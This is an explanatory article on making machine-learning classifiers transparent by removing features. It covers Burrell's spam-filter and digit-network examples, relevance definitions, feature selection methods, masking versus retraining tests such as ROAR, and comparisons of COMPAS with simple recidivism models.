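# Removing Features and Simplifying Models to Make Machine-Learning Classifiers Transparent

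## What does it mean to make a classifier transparent by removing features?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely repayers. It uses features, which are measured properties of each case, such as an applicant's income or whether an email contains a certain word. A modern classifier may combine thousands of features in ways that nobody specified in advance, so the people who run it and the applicants it rejects often cannot tell why it made a particular decision. One proposed remedy is feature removal, in which an engineer works out which features affect the outcome, drops the rest, and offers the smaller model as an explanation of how the decisions are made.

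Engineers mostly remove features for reasons other than transparency. *Feature Selection* (2016), a survey of the methods, lists better predictions, faster computation and lower storage, and mentions readability as a further benefit. The case for removing features to gain transparency needs more support than that. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an article in *Big Data & Society* by Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, is a good place to examine that case, and its examples are small enough to follow by hand.

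### A spam filter with 1,899 words

Burrell's main example is a spam filter whose vocabulary and weights match those in an exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. The exercise sheet, *Programming Exercise 6*, describes how to build such a filter. A script first puts each email in lower case, replaces every web address with the token "httpaddr", and cuts words down to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount". The vocabulary consists of the 1,899 words that occur at least 100 times in the spam corpus. (This already removes features, though its purpose is to stop the filter from learning chance patterns in rare words.) Each email then becomes a row of 1,899 numbers, with a 1 for each vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for each one it lacks. The row doesn't record word order or how often a word is repeated. For the sheet's sample email, a short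 note about the cost of hosting a website, the row has 45 ones.

The filter is a linear model, which means that it adds up a score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

Each x is 1 if the email contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is that word's weight, the amount by which its presence raises (if positive) or lowers (if negative) the score, and b is a constant. A score above zero means spam. In training, an algorithm (here a support vector machine) uses 4,000 labelled emails to search for weights that put the spam above zero and the rest below, with a penalty for each email on the wrong side. The filter in the exercise classified about 98.5% of new emails correctly.

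Burrell could read off the words with the highest weights, "our" (0.50) and "click" (0.46). *Spam Classification* (2018), a programmer's worked solution to the same exercise, lists the top fifteen. The next three are "remov", "guarante" and "visit", and "pleas" is tenth, at 0.26. Together, "our", "click" and "please" add about 1.23 to an email's score. Some of the list makes sense, since "guarantee" and "remove" sound like junk mail. But "our" is an odd word to have at the top, and the fifteen also include "lo", "ga" and "nbsp", which is web-page code for a space.

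Burrell then tested the filter on a scam email most people would recognise, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune. Human readers closely associate the word "Nigeria" with this kind of scam, but its weight in the filter is close to zero. The filter classed the email as spam until Burrell deleted the mention of money and the word "please".

Deleting a word changes its x from 1 to 0 and removes its weight from the score, so the letter's score must have been above zero by less than the deleted words contributed. "Please" and the money correctly explain what tipped the decision, but they poorly explain what it was based on, because all the other vocabulary words in the letter also helped raise the score above zero, many of them with small weights.

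Burrell's test also changed the letter without changing the filter. This is masking, which hides a feature from a trained model by replacing its value. Removing "please" from the vocabulary and retraining is a different operation, because the algorithm could shift weight onto other words that often appear in the same emails, and the new filter might still catch the letter. Both operations test whether a feature matters, but they can give different results.

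### Three kinds of opacity

This filter can be opaque even though anyone with the file can print every weight. Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The operator may be keeping the filter secret, for instance so that spammers cannot write around it. Or the weights may be public while most email users lack the training to read code, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. The third kind remains even for an expert with full access, who can read each weight but cannot hold all of them in mind together. Training optimises over 1,899 dimensions at once, and in Burrell's words, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), this does not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

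The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows this step from Burrell for its own account of opacity in AI governance. A disclosure law can break secrecy but does not help someone who cannot read what the company discloses. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that built-in explanations could help with both illiteracy and the mismatch with human reasoning, whereas secrecy is hard to solve and sometimes nobody would want to solve it. Shrinking the model does not solve secrecy either, because a company can withhold ten weights as easily as 1,899.

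Shrinking the model might fix the mismatch. A course page from École Polytechnique, which uses a dataset of the same size from the same public corpus, gives an example of the kind of very simple rule one would like: an email containing a certain number of words from a given list is spam 95% of the time. Such rules are hard to deduce from 1,899 dimensions, which the page gives as one reason to reduce the number of dimensions. Burrell devotes one sentence to this remedy, which she calls "feature extraction". This means analysing which features actually matter to the outcome and removing all the others from the model. The methods for doing this are a large subject.

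Burrell also gives the example of a neural network that reads handwritten digits, where the difficulty comes only partly from sheer numbers. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018) works through the version in Ng's course. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels, which gives 400 features. The network has 25 "hidden units" between the pixels and the answer, each of which computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one per digit, then do the same with the hidden units' values, for a total of 10,285 weights. After training on 5,000 images, the network got 94.8% of those same images right.

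A hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so one can draw its weights as a 20-by-20 picture. In these pictures, Burrell did not find the parts a person would name in describing a digit, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop. *Neural Networks Learning*, however, describes the units as rough detectors of "strokes and other patterns". The pictures alone are not enough to decide between these readings. Someone would have to check what each unit responds to and what it ignores.

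The pictures also change from one training run to the next. Training starts from small random weights, because units that started out identical would stay identical, and each run ends with a different set of weights. Accuracy on the training images varies by only about one percentage point between runs. A unit that looks like a stroke detector in one network may therefore have no counterpart in another that classifies digits just as well, and an explanation built on that unit describes one training run rather than how to recognise a 7. The linear spam filter is much more stable. The top-fifteen word lists in the exercise sheet and in *Spam Classification* have the same first ten words in the same order. They differ only further down, where one ends with "dollarnumb" (a sum in dollars) and the other with "hour".

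### What "feature extraction" means

Burrell uses "feature extraction" for what most engineers call feature selection. They usually use "feature extraction" to mean combining old features into new ones, which is also called feature construction. *Feature Selection on a Flare Forecasting Testbed* (2021) notes that the literature uses the terms loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

*DPDR* (2022) gives the example of a medical dataset with age, weight, height and blood pressure. Feature removal might drop height and leave the other three unchanged. Feature construction by principal component analysis, the standard method, would instead replace all four with three new quantities, PC1, PC2 and PC3, each a weighted sum of the original four. The constructed version keeps more of the information in the data, but a doctor who is told that a patient was flagged for a high PC2 learns very little.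 *Feature Selection* notes that selecting from the original features keeps their physical meaning, which construction loses. Reducing the number of features therefore makes a classifier transparent only if it is done by removal, or if someone can say in words what the new features stand for.

*Feature extraction*, a page in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, uses the term in yet another way, to mean turning raw text or images into numbers. It warns that this is "very different" from feature selection. Ng's exercise sheet uses the term the same way when it turns emails into zeros and ones. A reader who sees "feature extraction" in a technical paper should check which meaning is intended before taking the paper as evidence about Burrell's proposal.

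### What the small model is for

Suppose an engineer has reduced the 1,899-word filter to ten words. The engineer can replace the large filter with the small one. The explanation then matches the decisions exactly, because the small filter makes them, but it loses whatever accuracy the other 1,889 words provided. Alternatively, the engineer can keep running the large filter and use the ten-word model to describe it. This is called a surrogate model, and the engineer fits it to the large filter's outputs instead of the true labels. A more modest aim is to explain one decision at a time with a short list of reasons, such as "please" and the money in the scam letter. That list may be right for the letter but useless for the next email, where "please" comes from a relative.

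*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) separates four problems: designing a transparent model, explaining a model, explaining an outcome, and inspecting a black box's internals. Burrell's work with the digit network is closer to the last of these. Arguments about transparency go wrong when people mistake success at one of these tasks for success at another. For example, a ten-word filter that catches spam well is a good replacement for the old filter, but its success alone is no reason to believe that the old filter relied on those ten words.

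*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives one example of how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An interpretable model built as a sum of one curve per feature, and fitted directly to the true labels, had an AUC of 0.900. The loss is real but not large, and this is the result of only one study.

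### Accuracy and fidelity

Judging a small model takes two scores, which can differ widely. Accuracy is how well a model predicts the true labels. Fidelity is how closely a simplified model reproduces the outputs of the original model, whether or not those outputs are correct. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) counts fidelity among the most used measures of an explanation method.

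| Email | True label | Large filter | Simple model A | Simple model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | spam | legitimate | spam | legitimate |
| 3 | spam | spam | legitimate | spam |
| 4 | legitimate | spam | legitimate | spam |
| 5 | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate |
| Accuracy | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fidelity to the large filter | | | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

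Model A is the best spam filter in the table, but it describes the large filter badly. It would have let email 4 through, so the sender can't use it to find out why the large filter put that legitimate message in the spam folder. Model B repeats every mistake of the large filter, so it would be a poor replacement, but it is the model to use for explaining what the large filter does.

With only two categories, a small model and a large one disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. So if both are accurate, fidelity must also be high. If a large filter is right on 98.5% of emails and a small model is right on 95%, they must agree on at least 93.5%. Even so, if they agree on exactly 93.5%, the small model reproduces none of the large filter's errors, which are what people complain about.

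Even perfect fidelity would not show that two models work the same way. Model B gives the same five answers as the large filter but could be using quite different words to reach them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity more strictly, as agreement with the mechanisms that the model used to reach its prediction. That is closer to what people want from an explanation, but it is much harder to check, and "fidelity" without further comment normally means agreement of outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* acknowledges that fidelity does not measure some things that matter when choosing between a black box and a readable model, including whether a person can contest a decision or do something to change it.

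Burrell warns that a list of key criteria short enough for a person to manage, such as the ten spammiest words in an email, gives an understanding that is incomplete at best and falsely reassuring at worst. The scam letter shows both problems. A list with "please" and the money on it leaves out all the small weights that had brought the letter close to the threshold, and may lead the reader to think that the filter can recognise a stranger begging for cash, when it has only picked up a few words. Experiments can partly show how often she is right, and the first question is how engineers decide which features matter.

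## How are the features that matter found and the others removed?

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, defined relevance by comparison with the best classifier anyone could have. This ideal classifier, the Bayes classifier, has the true probability of each label for every combination of feature values, and it always picks the likeliest label. A feature is then

- strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the ideal classifier worse;
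- weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but there is some smaller set of features to which adding it would help;
- irrelevant otherwise.

In symbols, let Y be the label, Xᵢ the feature, and Sᵢ all the other features together. Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur together,

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ)

It is weakly relevant if this fails, but the same inequality holds with some subset Sᵢ′ of the other features in place of Sᵢ. (The symbols are a little broader than the words. A feature that moves the probability of spam from 60% to 70% passes the formula, though the best guess is "spam" either way.)

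An example shows why two grades of relevance are necessary. Let x₁, x₂ and x₄ be independent coin flips, and let x₃ be a copy of x₂. The label is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. x₄ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other values are.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows every value except x₁ can only guess the label, and learning x₁ determines it, so x₁ is strongly relevant. Removing x₂ loses no information as long as x₃ remains, but someone who knows only x₁ needs one of the two to determine the label, so x₂ and x₃ are both weakly relevant. x₄ is irrelevant because no combination of features makes it useful.

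The label is 1 half the time whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂, x₃ and x₄. A test that scores each feature separately would therefore discard all four, including the one that every classifier needs.

Kohavi and John used a slightly larger version of this puzzle to criticise existing definitions of relevance. Under one definition every feature was relevant, and under another none was. They concede that perfect copies are unlikely in practice, but ordinary data preparation has a similar effect. Engineers often turn a colour with four possible values into four yes-or-no features. Any three of these determine the fourth, so none of the four is strongly relevant, even if colour determines the outcome.

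### Three things "matters" can mean

In this sense, a feature is relevant if it carries information about the label, regardless of which model is used.

A feature's relevance doesn't determine whether it improves a given kind of model. Kohavi and John give an example in which the label is (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the model can only join features with AND. All three features are relevant, yet the best such model uses x₃ alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the others makes it less accurate. An irrelevant feature can also be useful. A feature that always equals 1 carries no information, but a linear model whose threshold is fixed at zero may need it, because its weight serves the same purpose as the constant b in the spam filter.

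In a third sense, a feature matters if the particular trained model uses it. One classifier for the XOR data might compute x₁ XOR x₂ and ignore x₃, while another computes x₁ XOR x₃ and ignores x₂. Both are always right, so examining the data cannot show which one a company is running. A rejected loan applicant presumably cares most about this third meaning, but the standard selection methods mostly address the first two, since engineers developed them to build accurate models.

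### Filters

A filter, in this context, is a method that scores features from the data before anyone trains a model (so one could use a filter to choose words for a spam filter). A common score is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The score is zero when a word gives no information about whether an email is spam, and one bit when the word determines the label and the labels are evenly split between spam and non-spam. An engineer can compute the score for all 1,899 words in moments, sort the words by score and keep the top ten.

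The XOR example defeats this score, which is zero for all four features. Redundancy is another problem. If two words nearly always occur together, both get high scores and both take up a place on the list, though the second adds almost nothing. A method with the name minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR) deals with this by building the list step by step. At each step it adds the feature X with the highest value of

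I(X; Y) − average of I(X; Z) over the features Z already chosen

In the XOR example, every relevance term is zero, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the method picks x₂, the copy x₃ then scores 0 − 1 = −1, while x₁ and x₄ both score 0. The method correctly rejects the copy, but it has no way to prefer x₁, which is indispensable, to x₄, which is pure noise. It also can't later drop a feature that turns out to be a bad choice.

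Some filters examine whole sets of features, and these can also go wrong. FOCUS, for example, searches for the smallest set that determines every label in the training data. Kohavi and John point out that if the data are medical records that include social security numbers, FOCUS will select only the social security number. That number identifies every patient in the training data, and hence every diagnosis, but it is useless for diagnosing new patients.

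Their other example is an artificial dataset with four features that jointly determine the label and a fifth that agrees with it 75% of the time. Filters generally select the fifth feature because it agrees with the label so often. A standard algorithm for building decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) then puts it at the top of the tree and builds the wrong tree, whereas without it the algorithm finds the correct one. But naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats features as independent given the label, is more accurate with the fifth feature (90.62%) than without it (87.50%). Whether to keep the feature therefore depends on the kind of model, which filters don't take into account.

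### Wrappers

A wrapper selects features by training the actual learning algorithm on each candidate set, estimating the resulting model's accuracy on held-out data, and keeping the best set. Testing every subset is manageable for ten features, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, but not for 1,899 words, where the number of subsets has 572 digits.

Wrappers therefore take shortcuts. Backward elimination starts with all n features, trains n models that each lack a different one, and permanently drops the feature whose loss hurts least. It then does the same with the n − 1 that remain. To get down to k features it has to fit

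n + (n − 1) + … + (k + 1) = n(n + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2

models. Going from 1,899 words to ten takes 1,803,995 fits. With five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models per candidate and tests each on a different fifth of the data, the number is about nine million. At one second per fit that is more than three months.

Forward selection works in the opposite direction, starting with no features and adding the one that helps most at each step. It takes less computation because the early models are small, but it fails on XOR, where no single feature helps, so the search stops without adding any. Backward elimination succeeds on XOR if the learning algorithm can represent it. Removing x₁ ruins the model, but at first any other single feature can be removed without harm. The search ends with x₁ and either x₂ or x₃, which are copies of each other, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

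Kohavi and John found much the same. On eight real datasets, a simple forward search raised the average accuracy of a decision-tree algorithm from 84.53% to 86.67% while using far fewer features. On a DNA dataset, it kept 11 of 180 features. With a second algorithm, it also kept 11, and nine of these were the same, which is decent evidence that those nine matter for more than one kind of model. But on six artificial datasets, most of them built around combinations of features, average accuracy fell from 86.06% to 76.47%, and on three of them the search selected no features.

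A backward search succeeded on one of those three, finding exactly the seven features out of ten that determined the label and reaching 100% accuracy. On the DNA data, though, it stopped too early, with 36 features and lower accuracy than the forward search had with 11, so neither direction is reliable in general.

Wrappers can also overfit. A search that tries thousands of subsets will find some that do well on the held-out data by luck, so the final accuracy has to be measured on cases the search did not use.

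A popular compromise is recursive feature elimination, which trains a model, drops the features with the smallest weights, and retrains. Halving the list each round reduces 1,899 words to fewer than ten in eight rounds. However, the method can drop a useful word whose weight is small only because the model gave some of that weight to a near-synonym.

### Selection during training

A third approach changes the training itself so that most weights come out as exactly zero. The best-known version is the lasso. For a linear model with N training cases, it chooses the weights that minimise

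(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part is the prediction error. For yes-or-no labels, engineers usually use an error measure designed for classification instead. The second part is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and λ sets its strength.

The lasso can set weights to exactly zero because it penalizes their absolute values. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves each weight from an unpenalized fit towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. A penalty on squared weights would shrink both by the same proportion and leave every feature in the model.

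The same arithmetic shows that the lasso has the drawback of also shrinking the weights it keeps. If two features are exact copies, a weight of 0.4 on one adds the same penalty as a weight of 0.2 on each, so the objective doesn't favor either choice. λ sets the strength of the penalty, but its value alone doesn't show how many features will remain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) says this kind of penalty gives only "weak, indirect control" over the number of features in a support vector machine.

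Someone who wants ten words can instead minimise the error while allowing at most ten nonzero weights. This is the most direct form of Burrell's proposal. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten words out of 1,899, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. According to Vidal and Ferry, however, researchers in 2016 found provably optimal sparse linear models for problems with hundreds to a few thousand features, and a 2026 method that runs on graphics processors handles up to 100,000. These solvers rule out large groups of subsets at once instead of checking each one.

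Iterative hard thresholding is quicker, but it may settle on a decent set of features rather than the best one. It starts with all weights at zero. In each round, it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then keeps the k largest, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the weights 0.31, −0.22, 0.05 and 0.18 become 0.31, −0.22, 0 and 0. Because every weight is adjusted in each round, a feature dropped in one round can return in a later one, which backward elimination doesn't allow. The method compares raw weights, so measuring income in dollars rather than thousands of dollars can change which features it keeps, unless the engineer first puts all features on a common scale.

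None of this helps with XOR as long as the model is linear. The best linear fit to the table above gives every feature a weight of zero, so even a perfect solver will return those weights.

### Why three components are not three features

Principal component analysis also produces a short list of inputs, but these are weighted sums of the original features, as in the medical example earlier. The first is

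PC₁ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

with weights (whose squares add up to 1) that make PC₁ vary as much as possible from case to case. The second component does the same among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. An engineer might keep three components and train a linear classifier on them:

score = b + v₁PC₁ + v₂PC₂ + v₃PC₃

The classifier still depends on all 1,899 words, even though it appears to have only three inputs. When the sums are substituted back in, word number j has the weight v₁a₁ⱼ + v₂a₂ⱼ + v₃a₃ⱼ, which is almost never exactly zero. To explain a decision in terms of words, someone would have to go through all 5,697 component weights.

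The analysis also computes its components without using the label. In the XOR data, the first component sensibly merges x₂ with its copy. But x₁ and the noise x₄ vary equally, so their variance gives no basis for keeping one over the other.

### Masking a trained model

Finding out which features an existing model uses requires an experiment on that model. Most models can't run with an input missing, so a removed feature has to be replaced with another value, and the results depend heavily on the replacement.

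Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features and recording what changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they record (one prediction, say, or the error over a whole dataset), and how they condense the results into scores or a short list. For the removal itself, some put in a zero or another fixed value. Zero is natural for a word in an email, where it means the word is absent, but an applicant whose income becomes zero is now a person with no income. Other methods draw replacement values from the rest of the data. Still others draw only values that are plausible given the features that remain, and average the results:

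F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model and S is the set of retained features. Covert and colleagues proved that only this last option keeps the model's predictions from different feature sets consistent with one another and with the data distribution.

That is a strong argument, but the option can mislead anyone who wants to know which features a model uses. The classifier that computes x₁ XOR x₂ ignores x₃. If x₂ is removed, its value can still be inferred from x₃, so the averaged output doesn't change and x₂ appears unimportant. If x₃ is added when only x₁ is present, the output jumps from one half to the correct answer, so x₃ appears important even though the classifier ignores it. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that features can seem important without being used, and suggest other kinds of removal for people interested in the model's mechanism.

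Replacing x₂ with a fresh coin flip would give the right result here, because the output changes when x₂ is replaced but not when x₃ is. However, the coin flip also creates cases with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, which never occur in the data. The XOR classifier still gives sensible outputs for these cases because it is a simple formula, but real models often don't.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines a problem with permutation importance, a widely used score that measures how much a model's error rises when a single feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Shuffling can create impossible cases, and the model has to make predictions for them. For example, shuffling pregnancy status in medical data produces pregnant men.

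A simulation tested how shuffling affects the importance scores of correlated features, using data generated from a known formula, a weighted sum of ten features. The first five had equal weights, so they should have been equally important. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made them look more important than the other three, and frequently more important than a feature with a larger true weight. This happened with neural networks and with random forests, which average many decision trees. Shuffling created cases where one of the pair was high and the other low. The models had no training data for such cases, and their errors there inflated the scores. Linear models still ranked the features accurately because they extrapolate along a straight line, which was correct in this simulation.

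The effect also occurs in real data. For a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled its values, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling.

How badly shuffling distorts a feature's measured importance depends on the model, and linear models aren't safe once they contain products of features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted models to a classic dataset of Boston house prices. In a linear model that included products of pairs of features, ordinary shuffling gave one land-zoning feature an importance of about 220, the highest of all. When they allowed only replacement values that fit the neighbourhood's other features, the figure fell to 0.72. A second way of restricting the values gave 54, so the result also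 depends on which restriction is used. Their random forest was much less affected.

Even with better shuffling, correlation between features can lower their importance scores. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct restricted importance of x₁ is 0.1667 when the features are independent and 0.0332 when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, although the weight of x₁ in the formula is the same in both cases. Much like strong relevance, the restricted score measures only what x₁ adds beyond the other features, and a feature that is strongly correlated with another adds little.

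### Retraining without the feature

Retraining avoids impossible inputs, since the new model learns from data without the feature. But the new model may rely on different features from the old one. A classifier retrained on the XOR data without x₂ will use x₃ instead and be right every time. Someone might conclude that x₂ didn't matter, though the old classifier relied on it completely.

Retraining is still the right choice for a ten-word spam filter that will replace the large one, because the old constant b suited emails scored with the full vocabulary.

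Masking features can give very different results from retraining without them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. So most of the first network's drop came from the unfamiliarity of the damaged images, and only a modest part from lost information.

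They used this finding to build a test for explanation methods, called remove and retrain (ROAR). They use a method to rank each image's pixels by importance, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour in both the training and test images, and train new networks on the modified images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are replaced. Several popular methods did no better than random selection, and only two of the techniques that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat it.

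Hooker and colleagues insisted on retraining, and a test on artificial data shows why. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and they deliberately ranked these four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't change until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

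One weakness of the test, noted by Hooker and colleagues, is that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), a study of text classifiers, addressed this by re-ranking the remaining words after each round of removal. On a diabetes dataset in that study, two rankings that had not passed the original test passed the revised one.

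Leakage is a more serious flaw. If a method ranks the pixels of a bird highest and the test paints them grey, the grey patch still has the bird's outline, and the new network can learn to classify images by such outlines. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this on real images and found that the pattern of removed pixels alone held almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. So an excellent ranking could fail the test because it traces the object so well. The text study also found leakage, but less of it on real datasets than on artificial ones.

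*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one repair, which is to fill the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels so that the outline is harder to detect. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes training the network from the start on images with randomly missing patches, chosen without regard to the image or its label. The network is then used to missing patches and can't learn to infer the label from their positions. This partly combines the advantages of masking and retraining, because the network being tested is also the one being explained. But it requires control over the training, which an outsider examining a company's finished classifier won't have.

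Even with repairs, retraining takes a lot of computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks ROAR among the more defensible tests of whether an explanation is faithful, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use. ROAR also scores an explanation method across a whole dataset, so, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out, it does not directly assess the explanation of any specific case, such as the one a rejected applicant receives.

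## How few features can a classifier use and stay accurate?

An engineer can use these methods to cut almost any classifier down to two features, but the result may be useless. The best-known case where two features were enough comes from US criminal justice.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its questionnaire has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It gives a score from 1 to 10. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* lists scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

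Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with much simpler predictors. They used records compiled by the news organisation ProPublica on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which show who reoffended within two years. They fitted one logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability, to seven features: age, sex, the charge, its severity, and three counts of past offences. They fitted another to only age and the number of prior convictions. They also paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to make predictions for 1,000 of the defendants from short descriptions. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was the prediction.

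The accuracies below come from Dartmouth College's press release, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and two accounts of the study, Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* and Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The first row is calculated from the share of the 1,000 defendants who reoffended, which was 48%.

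| Predictor | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "won't reoffend" | 0 | 52% |
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 67% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | 7 | 67% |

The two-feature model rates young people with many convictions as high-risk, which Farid called "kind of obvious". It matches COMPAS partly because COMPAS isn't very accurate. All these predictors are only about 15 percentage points more accurate than one that ignores the defendant.

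Dressel and Farid properly tested feature removal when they cut their model from seven features to two, and it lost no accuracy. Their comparison of the two-feature model with COMPAS is not such a test, because they didn't have the COMPAS questionnaire answers and could not drop them one by one. Their models also had the advantage of being trained on defendants from the same county as those in the test.

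The company, equivant, objected to this last point in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, arguing that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-feature model on the same data, which would inflate its accuracy. But a model with two weights and a constant can barely overfit thousands of cases. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, tested the seven-feature regression on defendants left out of its training and found that its accuracy was still comparable to the lay majority's 67%. The data itself is a more serious worry, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled the two-year dataset. The comparison between predictors is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

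### What COMPAS depends on

Two classifiers with accuracies of 67% and 65% could agree on as few as 32% of defendants. The lay majority and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, according to Dartmouth College, so both were right about 507 people and both were wrong about 185. They gave opposite predictions for the other 308, and each was right about half the time. Replacing one with the other would barely change the accuracy, but it would change the prediction for almost a third of the defendants.

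The figure of 137 features is also misleading. The company equivant replied that most of the questions assess a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has "six inputs only". According to the published description cited in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), the score for general reoffending combines the defendant's current age, their age at first arrest, and three subscales built from 4, 12 and 10 questions. The company's six inputs are presumably mostly subscales of this kind. The fair comparison is therefore between two features and about 28, still a large difference.

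Rudin and colleagues then tried to work out how the score depends on age. The company's guide for practitioners gives a linear formula in which age lowers the score and everything except the two ages can only raise it. If the formula is right, people with no criminal record should have the lowest score at each age, and those lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age increases. In the 2018 preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, they instead fall by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 per year up to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. The company answered that the formula in the guide was only informal, and Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that it is an equation.

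After subtracting the age curve, they found that criminal history predicted surprisingly little of what was left. This is weak evidence, because they were missing 22 of the 26 questionnaire items and found a somewhat clearer pattern when they counted arrests instead of charges. But it suggests that COMPAS does something other than combine age with past crimes. Someone who took the two-feature model as an explanation of COMPAS would probably be right about age but could be quite wrong about convictions.

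One of ProPublica's arguments that COMPAS is racially biased has a similar problem. Its reporters fitted a model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had a large weight in the model, and concluded that race affects the scores. But a model can imitate COMPAS well using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. When Rudin and colleagues predicted what remained of the general score after subtracting age's contribution, their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it.

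### When accuracy hides the value of a feature

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on four datasets. Accuracy on the original dataset was much the same as before, at 64% for lay people who were told after each answer whether they were right, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression.

The second dataset concerned violent crime in the same county. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, while lay people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without. Only 11% of these defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so a classifier that uses no features and predicts "no" for everyone is also right 89% of the time.

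The other two datasets, from a midwestern and a southwestern state, included ten more risk factors, such as education, employment and drug use. Adding them hardly changed the regression's accuracy but improved its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. Few people in these datasets had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no". If one person has a 10% risk and another 40%, features that tell them apart don't change either prediction, but they matter a great deal to an agency that can supervise only half of those released. In the southwestern state, the riskiest half according to the full regression contained 80% of the people who later returned to prison, compared with 58% for the half that lay people picked.

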